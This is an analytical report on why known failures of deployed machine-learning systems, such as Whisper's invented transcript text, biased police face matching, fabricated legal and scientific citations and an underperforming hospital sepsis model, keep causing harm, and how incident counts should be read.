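# Why known failures of deployed machine-learning systems keep causing harm

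## What a hazardous output failure is, and where prevention can break down

Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Organisations use it to transcribe visits to the doctor, search police photographs for a suspect's face, flag benefit claims as fraudulent and steer cars. Some of its outputs are wrong, and some of these errors hurt people. Many of the errors are of kinds that researchers had described in print years earlier. They may keep happening because present methods cannot remove them, or because the people who could have prevented them did not hear of them in time or had other priorities. The evidence comes from computer science, safety engineering, law and journalism, which use different terms for the same things.

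### Terms

A *model* is the program that training produces. It takes an input, such as a sound recording, and returns an output, such as text. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, is a speech-recognition model. An *application* is a product or procedure that uses a model, such as a tool that records a consultation and files a note in the patient's record. The *provider* develops and supplies the model or system, and the *deployer*, here a clinic, uses it in its own work.

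An *output failure* is an output that is wrong or unsuitable for how someone uses it. Standard software engineering vocabulary, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts for AI, ties failure to a system's specified limits. That works badly for machine learning because a system can meet its specification and still do damage. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes unintentional failures as cases where a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

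A *hazardous output failure* is an output failure that can lead to physical, financial or social harm if people or machines act on it. For example, if a transcription model adds a drug that nobody mentioned to a medical record, a doctor may act on the error. Adding "Thank you for watching!" to the subtitles of a home video does little harm.

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. An example is a clinic where invented sentences can enter the record and nobody compares the notes with what the patient said. Analysts who use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) look for such states before release. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as a wrong prescription based on a false note. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines incidents in much the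 same way but uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. Under both uses of "hazard", the source of danger may lie in the design, the training or the operating context as well as in the model.

Finally, a *known failure mode* is a type of failure that somebody had publicly documented before the event. Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue already listed distribution shift (a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use) and incomplete testing (not trying the system under realistic conditions). If a transcription tool breaks down in noisy rooms in 2026 because its makers tested it only in quiet ones, that failure mode is known, even if nobody foresaw the particular sentence it got wrong. A description of a failure mode is useful when it is narrow enough for an engineer to test for. One as broad as "speech recognition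 makes mistakes" would make every transcription error a known failure.

### Four kinds of dysfunction

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, sorted failures by how the technology itself went wrong. They started from a public repository of more than 800 cases that journalists had helped to collect, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product presented as AI or data-driven malfunctioned and caused the reported harm. They then tagged these cases in repeated rounds, merging tags until four categories remained. Because the repository held cases that had attracted attention, the categories are a guide to what kinds of failure exist but provide little evidence of how common each one is.

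*Impossible tasks* are tasks no version of the system could perform. Inferring criminality from a face is impossible in concept because nothing connects the two. Raji and colleagues argue that predicting crime is impossible in practice because accurate data on where crimes occur does not exist. Police records reflect where officers patrolled and which victims came forward, as well as where crimes occurred.

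*Engineering failures* come from design choices, careless execution or missing safety features. The developers of Idaho's formula for disability assistance had to throw out two-thirds of their historical records because of errors, and they built the formula from the rest. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence by waving. The sensor could register other movements as a wave, and the device had no failsafe for that case.

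*Failures after deployment* appear when a system encounters changed conditions, attackers or uses its designers had not planned for. A Google search on what to do during a seizure returned a list of things not to do, because the underlying language model handled negation badly. Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's face searches on images unsuitable for the software.

*Failures of communication* are false or misleading claims about what a product can do. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition product, at its default setting, to compare members of the US Congress with a set of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence. But Amazon had used 80% or 85% in its own promotion, and the advice to use a higher threshold was in manuals that users did not read.

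One product can fail in several of these ways. IBM's Watson for cancer care suffered from both fragmented patient data and sales promises that such data could not support. The categories still matter because each calls for different preventive action. More testing will help if a formula is badly built, but if the task is impossible, the only remedy is not to build the system. As *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out, other taxonomies classify the harm rather than the breakdown behind it, so they are less useful for asking why a failure was not prevented.

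### Why dysfunction is a matter of safety

A product that does not work can be a safety problem as well as a consumer-protection one. Raji and colleagues argue that most debate about AI policy assumes that the systems work, and then asks whether they are fair, explainable or too powerful. A system that does not work has little benefit to weigh against its harms, which can still be severe. Michigan's MiDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

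Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give a definition that shows where the line runs. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost passes some threshold. Safety then means reducing two things: risk, which is the expected cost when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, which covers harms whose probabilities nobody knows. Ordinary training does something else. It minimises

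$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i),$$

the average over $m$ examples of a loss $L$ that measures how far the model's answer $h(x_i)$ lies from the correct answer $y_i$. The loss is usually an abstract distance with no human cost in it, and the average contains only situations that occur in the training data. A model can score very well on this measure and still make rare errors that ruin somebody.

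Most malfunctions are not safety problems under this definition. Varshney and Alemzadeh excluded spam filters and media recommendations because errors there cause no immediate severe harm. Automatic transcription becomes a safety problem when somebody uses the transcript as a medical record, even though the model and its errors stay the same.

The definition also leaves room for *safeguards*, technical or human measures that prevent a failure or stop it from doing harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish designs that exclude the danger altogether, safety margins, systems that stop or hand over to a person when they are unsure, and procedures such as audits, training and warnings. Safeguards are often missing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) re-examined two fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The Tesla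 failed to recognise a truck and the Uber car a pedestrian, but both companies were in effect testing in public and should have expected such errors. US accident investigators put more emphasis on the inadequate safeguards. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but "rarely did so", and Tesla's check on the driver's hands did not keep the driver's attention on the road.

### From a finding to a repaired product

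For a research finding to prevent harm, people have to describe the failure, find a remedy, and turn it into a tool that others can use. A team then has to adopt the tool, and someone has to check the product in use and repair the faults that turn up. The sentences that Whisper invents are a good example to trace through these steps.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1.4% of Whisper's transcripts of short interview clips contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Such plausible falsehoods from a language model are called *hallucinations*. The researchers ran 13,140 clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, expecting real speech to come out the same both times and invented text to differ, and checked the suspicious clips by hand. The true rate is probably higher, because this method missed inventions that were identical in both runs.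 Of the affected transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or made-up illnesses. The rate of hallucination was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses seem to trigger the problem. The researchers judged harm from the content of the invented text and did not observe anyone being hurt by it.

A failure can go undescribed because the usual tests leave out the conditions that produce it. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) searched two collections of online audio for hallucinations. Only 0.41% of clips qualified in the collection whose clips were cut to contain speech, compared with 54.70% in the uncut collection. A team that tests only on clips cut to contain speech may therefore conclude that it has no problem.

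Whisper writes text with a language model guided by sound, which keeps producing likely sentences when the sound contains no speech. Researchers have since developed remedies. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a method that cuts inventions on non-speech audio by over 80%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) lowered the rate on their own test set from 86.88% to 27.33% by altering the model's internal signals. But a remedy can stall progress if it replaces one failure with another. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had trained it to write nothing over noise. It wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips, against 61.9% for Zolkepli's baseline version of Whisper, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people really spoke, against 69.8%. Zolkepli's own retrained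 version did better on both measures, writing words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovering 82.7% of spoken phrases. However, it wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without speech, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

Next, other people need to be able to use the remedy. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) lists the sentences that Whisper invents most often, and a developer can use the list as a filter. Zolkepli found that such a list works once the developer knows a clip is blank; otherwise it may delete a sentence that somebody really said. Whisper's own code also has settings that limit inventions, but a developer who switches to vLLM, a program for running models in production, loses four of them.

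A team may know all this and still keep its current model. In 2026 developers were downloading the same baseline version, whisper-large-v3, about 4.6 million times a month, some eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Zolkepli thinks the main reason is language coverage, since Whisper handles 99 languages and the rival handles 25. Buyers of finished products may also accept known errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators noticed errors in the notes of most of the "AI scribes" that the province later approved for doctors. The errors included hallucinations, whatever speech model each scribe used. A news account, *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, reports that among the 20 approved vendors, nine products invented patient information, 12 recorded something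 wrongly and 17 missed key details. The test used only two simulated consultations, so it cannot yield reliable error rates, but it did show buyers the problem before they chose. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reported that the buyers had given the accuracy of the notes relatively little weight in the scoring.

The remaining safeguard is for people to check the output during use. The AI scribes were not required to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed the notes, and the auditor recommended adding that requirement. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that humans were still part of the process, but this helps only if they notice the errors. *Calm-Whisper* suggests that reviewers can recognise most of the text that Whisper invents in the middle of speech. Zolkepli is less hopeful about sentences that Whisper invents during silence, because they look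 like any others on the page.

A fix that works may still not reach everyone, because a provider can update only the service it runs. A downloaded copy stays as it was until its user replaces it. OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and when Koenecke and colleagues reran their 187 worst clips that December, only 12 still produced invented text. But Zolkepli's figure of 61.9% on silence, from nearly three years later, comes from a downloadable version. Zolkepli also argues that newer models inherit the fault because their makers train them on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the bad ones, which leaves no recordings whose correct transcript is empty. The evidence is mixed, since *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that one such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than the original on long recordings.

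### Can't fix, didn't know, no reason to

A known failure can recur because prevention broke down at any of these points. From outside, the breakdowns look alike because the product is still faulty in each case. Three claims in particular need to be distinguished.

- Nobody can fix the failure. If so, every group that tries will end up either with the failure or with a system too weak to use, including groups that badly want to succeed. One comparable product without the failure is strong evidence against this.
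- Nobody knew of it in time. Dates decide this one: did a test report, a complaint or a warning reach the people in charge before the harm? A published paper is not enough, since a hospital's purchasing office may never see it. If ignorance was the cause, telling them should lead to a repair.
- Nobody had sufficient reason to fix it. Here the people in charge knew, had a workable remedy, and left it unused or withdrew it. The most telling observation is a repair that follows a fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract, with no new technique in between.

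British police offer an unusually clear example of the last. Forces compare images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. Government-commissioned tests put the false positive rate at 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects, according to Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. Police leaders first heard of the bias in September 2024, the news site DESIblitz reports, and responded by requiring a closer resemblance before the software offered a match. The share of searches with a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained that they were getting fewer suspects and successfully lobbied for the old system, as Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition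 technology*. The stricter setting may have lost some correct matches, but the forces knew about the failure and had a way to reduce it. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not known about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the police and the Home Office.

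Whisper is harder to classify. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 clips through speech-recognition products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms and found no comparable invented text, which counts against the idea that nobody could do better. The comparison somewhat favors the rivals, because the researchers had picked those clips for Whisper's failures and did not search as hard for clips on which another product would fail. They also did not test whether any rival could match Whisper's 99 languages. Avoiding invented sentences was possible in 2023, but the comparison does not show whether it was possible without giving up something that Whisper's users wanted more. Zolkepli's results suggest that some trade-off remained three years later.

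## How often known failures recur, and what the counts can show

The police forces and the buyers of AI scribes knew about errors and went ahead anyway, but two examples cannot show how common this is. Measuring that would require a list of incidents and, for each type of failure, a rough estimate of how often people used the system. Several organisations keep lists, but usage figures are much scarcer. Without those figures, a growing list may mean that systems are getting worse, that more people use them, or that more journalists write about them.

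### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and an editor approves it and links it by hand to an incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. One incident can have many reports, and they may disagree. When a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline reported that 24 workers went to hospital and another that 54 received treatment. By September 2026 the newest incident was number 1697, though the numbering doesn't give an exact count of incidents.

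The AIAAIC repository, from which Raji and colleagues drew their 283 cases, also relies on editors who work mostly from press coverage. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan the world's news for articles about AI incidents and group those that seem to describe the same event. It covers far more outlets than a few editors could read, but it still relies on news coverage.

A case reaches any of these lists only if someone realises that software played a part and a journalist finds it worth a story. Fatal car crashes easily meet both conditions, but a failed benefit claim goes unlisted if the claimant never learns why it failed. The totals therefore reflect attention as well as harm, and a case may be added years after it was reported. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, based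 on a news story from October 2022. Another officer's misuse of the same brand of reader was added that week, so editors may have gone back for older cases once the subject interested them.

That example also shows how broad the lists are. Of five recent incidents on the database's front page that month, two were about police officers stalking people with plate readers, one was about a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and one was about an attacker who had used ChatGPT in planning to stab children. Only the fifth, in which an AI scribe wrote in an Australian patient's record that she took psychedelic mushrooms, was clearly a software error. The database's total therefore includes a good deal of deliberate misuse and is not a count of malfunctions.

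Recurrences are also hard to count because a repeat may not get its own number in the database. Russo and colleagues explain that events whose causes and harms closely resemble those of an earlier incident are classed as "variants", which makes sense in a catalogue of failure types. The databases are better for establishing when failures happened. If a record from 2021 describes the same failure as one from 2026, the later provider or deployer could have known about it.

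### Invented legal citations

Court records provide a better count over time of one known failure, in which a language model cites a case that doesn't exist. The citation can be perfectly formed, but because it gives the case's name, court and place in the published reports, anyone with access to a legal database can check it. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to do so, and judges often publish their findings.

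In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the full text of the fake case with working links, some of which led to other fakes. Both databases removed the case within days.

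The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but it did not. Willison (2025) reports that by May 2025, a database started that spring by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from May. The total was 979 in mid-December 2025 and 2,334 by late November 2026.

Ignorance can explain only some of these cases. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, wrote that after news stories, professional training and warnings from judges, lawyers had no excuse for not knowing about the problem (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Two months later Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised to a judge for a filing with invented citations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited a made-up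 precedent, promised not to do it again, and ended up before the state's Supreme Court. UNC Law Library concludes that the cases reveal no "unknown failure" in either the software or the lawyers.

People without lawyers account for about 60% of the American cases, and many of them may never have heard of *Mata*. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, point out that the guides American courts give these people do not mention AI, invented citations or the penalties for them.

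Charlotin includes a case if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He also includes some cases in which AI use remained unconfirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Others use different criteria. At the start of June 2026, his database held 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning label on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British tracker that openly mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. All of these counts miss any fake that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not write about.

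### Why the count fell in 2026

The number of new cases began to fall in 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's figures as 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools. He considers hallucination "mostly a technical issue" and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, a known failure that lawyers kept repeating for three years is now going away because providers fixed it.

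Part of the fall is probably due to late recording. Fortune (2026) reported that the database held 1,459 cases in late May, so it grew by 875 in the following six months. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the court's decision, only about 670 decisions date from those months (376 from the third quarter, 117 from the fourth and roughly 177 from the last five weeks of the second), and the other 200 or so must be older decisions added late. This rough calculation suggests that the counts for recent quarters will keep growing. The third quarter needs only 59 more cases to match the second. The fourth-quarter figure means little yet, since the newest decisions are the most likely to be missing.

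Court decisions also lag behind filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions over a brief from the previous year. Some decisions in the 2026 figures therefore concern text that people produced with 2025 models.

Whether the models were getting better by then depends on which ones people used. According to an AFP report in *Digital Journal*, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), people who filed such errors had most often used chatbots. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier models had. Newer models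 also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

A test from November 2026 is more favourable to Charlotin. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and had them cite statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations, but some small models that anyone can download invented up to 23.8% of theirs, and one trained specially for law invented 11.1%. Statutes are probably easier to memorise than case law, because there are far fewer of them. Still, the two tests are compatible if the free chatbots caught up during 2026, or if more people moved to better ones.

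Sanctions are a weaker explanation for the timing. Judges have imposed them since 2023, and the number of cases rose steeply for more than two years afterwards. In early 2025 a federal court in Indiana remarked that lesser sanctions had failed to deter anyone. Penalties have since grown, and in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. If fear of punishment caused the fall, cases involving lawyers should drop faster than those involving people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose, but Robert's quarterly totals do not separate the two groups.

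Citation checkers could have had a larger effect, because they catch exactly the error that the counts are best at recording. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones, and a connector that lets an AI assistant look cases up as it writes. To see how well AI could do the checking, Liu and colleagues planted errors in old appellate briefs. The test set, which *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) documents, has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found these shares of each kind:

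| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
| Citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| Real case misrepresented | 84.0% |
| Quotation not in the case | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Judging by the other figures, wide use of checkers would eliminate nearly all fake cases but leave a fair number of false quotations and misstated rulings.

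The errors in briefs may be shifting from invented cases to misstatements of real ones. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law attached to real cases. Robert links to a November report in *Texas Lawyer* whose headline raises the same possibility. Charlotin records such errors when a court finds them, but they take longer to find. A judge can discover a fake case in a minute but has to read a real one to see that a brief misstates it. Of 50 entries in his database for 3–15 December 2025, 41 involved at least one invented case or other authority, and only eight rested on false quotations or misstatements alone. A similar tally for late 2026 would show whether the mix of errors that courts notice has shifted, but not how many errors they overlook.

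Even so, I would not dismiss the improvement.

More legal drafting now involves AI, so a level or falling count implies fewer recorded errors per use. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara County with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. That estimate is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors against filings from Charlotin's database and filings that predate ChatGPT. Given this rise in use, the rate of fake cases has probably fallen because of better models, better checking before filing, or both. The published figures cannot separate these causes or show how many subtler errors have replaced the fake cases.

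### Invented references in science

Nobody knows how many citations lawyers file in a year, but the total is easier to establish in science because papers and their reference lists are public. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host manuscripts before peer review, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

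The researchers first searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references had failed to match even before ChatGPT existed, because of odd formatting or gaps in the indexes, so they used the rate from those years as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as fake.

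The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The four collections had an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August held until December. Fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that language models caused the rise. The data end before the number of court cases began to fall, so the two series do not conflict.

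An audit like this can badly overcount fabricated citations. İlter (2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*) had reported in January that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to an existing work. After a reader's question, İlter found that software errors explained most of that figure. The software had read the references from PDF files, garbled many of the identifiers, and counted the garbled ones as missing works. When İlter took the references from the papers' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated.

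Zhao and colleagues subtract a baseline, which corrects for errors of this kind as long as the errors stay constant over time. It would not help if, for example, authors had begun to cite more works that the indexes lack. Their estimate may also be too low, because a search that looks only for nonexistent titles will miss some fabrications that mix real and false details. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were such mixtures, and two of those carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. The search will also miss citations to real papers that do not support the claim attached to them, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common.

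The study also measured how many errors get past moderators, reviewers and editors. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions passed moderation, although arXiv moderators do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers then followed 2,241 bioRxiv manuscripts with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. Most journals evidently did not look up the titles, which is one of the easiest checks to make.

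### More use can outweigh fewer failures

An invented reference in a physics paper may only waste a reader's time. One in a legal brief can cost somebody a case: in December 2025 a court in Oregon permanently dismissed a party's claims after a lawyer filed fake citations. To get from errors to harm, one has to multiply four quantities:

$$\text{expected harms} = N \times p \times (1 - c) \times h$$

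Here $N$ is exposure, the number of uses in which a failure could do harm. The failure rate $p$ is the share of those uses that produce a failure, $c$ is the share of failures caught in time, and $h$ is the chance that an uncaught failure does harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people use a system 10 million times a year, that it fails once in 1,000 uses, and that checks catch 90% of the failures. It fails 10,000 times a year, and 1,000 of those failures get through. The provider then improves the system so that it fails once in 5,000 uses. Partly because of this improvement, people now use it 100 million times a year. It fails 20,000 times, and if checks still catch 90% of failures, 2,000 get through. If one uncaught failure in 100 hurts somebody, the number of harms rises from 10 to 20 a year, even though each use is one-fifth as likely to hurt somebody.

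If checking and severity stay the same, harm falls only when the failure rate drops by a larger factor than use grows. If use grows tenfold, a provider who reports a fivefold improvement and a critic who reports twice as many injuries may both be right. Injuries can therefore rise even when someone has tried to fix the fault. Whether the provider or deployer should have chosen to expand use so quickly remains an open question.

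The other terms can change too. If people check less carefully because errors have become rare, and catch 80% of failures instead of 90%, 4,000 of the improved system's failures get through. $h$ also rises when people who used a tool to draft emails start using it for court filings or medical notes.

Court records measure something else again. A case enters Charlotin's database when the person filing missed the error and the court then caught it and wrote about it. In the formula, that means replacing $h$ with $d$, the chance that a court notices and records an error that the filer missed:

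$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times p \times (1 - c) \times d$$

Suppose 1,000 filings contain fake cases and courts record 60% of these filings, or 600. If 1,000 filings that misstate real cases then replace them and courts record 20%, the count falls to 200, even though just as many filings mislead the court. The number of unrecorded filings rises from 400 to 800.

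## Technical limits: errors that current training and testing leave in place

Developers can work on the failure rate $p$ more directly than on the other three quantities that determine how much harm a system does. Current methods cannot always reduce it enough, and developers may underestimate it because the usual test gives a much lower rate than users will experience.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

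Developers usually test a model on examples picked at random from their data and kept out of training. The score predicts fairly well how the model will do on new examples from the same source, but it can be a poor guide under distribution shift, when the new examples differ from the original data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink was an excellent clue in the collected photographs because a doctor had already made the judgment. A program meant to help with that judgment will mostly be given photographs of unmarked skin. The usual test cannot reveal the problem, since its photographs contain ink too, and a program that ignored the ink would score lower.

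D'Amour and colleagues mainly studied another cause of failure, *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the usual test. The equation $x + y = 10$ is underspecified in the same way, since it allows both $x = 5$ and $x = 9$. Suppose both the colour and the outline of a lesion indicate cancer in a set of photographs. One model may rely on colour and another on outline, and they will get the same score. If a clinic then buys a camera that distorts colours, only the first model fails. Which model a developer gets can depend on the random numbers that training starts from.

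To see how common this is, the researchers trained image, language and medical models several times, changing only arbitrary settings such as those random numbers. They then ran *stress tests*, which compare groups of patients, use data from changed conditions, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. In every application they examined, versions of a model that had tied on the usual test behaved differently from one another on the stress tests. A mismatch between training and use can't fully explain this, because it should have made all the versions worse by about the same amount. A provider who retrains a model on the same data can therefore get the same test score but different faults.

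If many models get the same test score, some of them may rely on reliable clues, and developers could choose those. D'Amour and colleagues found that this need not lower the score, but developers have to know which behaviour to test for.

### Artificial tests and real changes

For years, researchers mostly tested how image classifiers cope with change by altering existing pictures, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Such changes are easy to define and can be applied to any picture. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 models under 213 test conditions to check whether success on altered pictures carried over to new, unaltered ones. All the models classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the natural tests used newly collected photographs or video frames.

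A more accurate model tends to do better on every test, so the researchers had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary models on the new pictures against their accuracy on the old ones and fitted a trend line, $\beta$. A model's *effective robustness* is its distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one.

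Most techniques for making image models robust did not raise their accuracy under natural changes above what their standard test accuracy predicted. Robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, the best result on freshly collected photographs was about two percentage points above the prediction, and one model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below it. Models hardened against tiny malicious changes to a picture did better than predicted on the worst of several near-identical video frames. But the hardening reduced their general accuracy so much that, on one of the two video tests, their accuracy on those frames was still 8.5 percentage points lower than that of similar models without it.

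People classify the original ImageNet photographs and one of the newly collected sets about equally well. The new pictures were therefore not simply harder, and a system that classifies both well is possible in principle.

These results describe image classifiers from 2020. Developers have since moved to much larger and more varied training sets, the approach that helped most, so the gaps may well have narrowed. A team still cannot list in advance every difference between its data and the world, so a test with artificial noise is a weak substitute for testing the system where people will use it.

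### A sepsis model in the hospital

Outside researchers have repeatedly tested a model for predicting sepsis, which makes it an unusually well-documented example. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updates the score every few minutes, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

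Researchers usually grade such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of the patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

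In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms and more missed cases, but it would not have changed the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Tuning might have changed it, so that part of the objection is stronger.

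The gap arose mainly from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a definition of little clinical value. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, so even perfect predictions would not help patients whose sepsis doctors overlook.

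In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the model depended on what doctors already knew. They tested it three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
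| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Only the last row matters to a doctor who does not yet suspect anything, and there the model did slightly worse than chance. Prediction is harder for any model early in a hospital stay, when the record contains little data. But the first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from suspicions doctors already had.

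Distribution shift also contributed. Epic had built the model on data from three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan's. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

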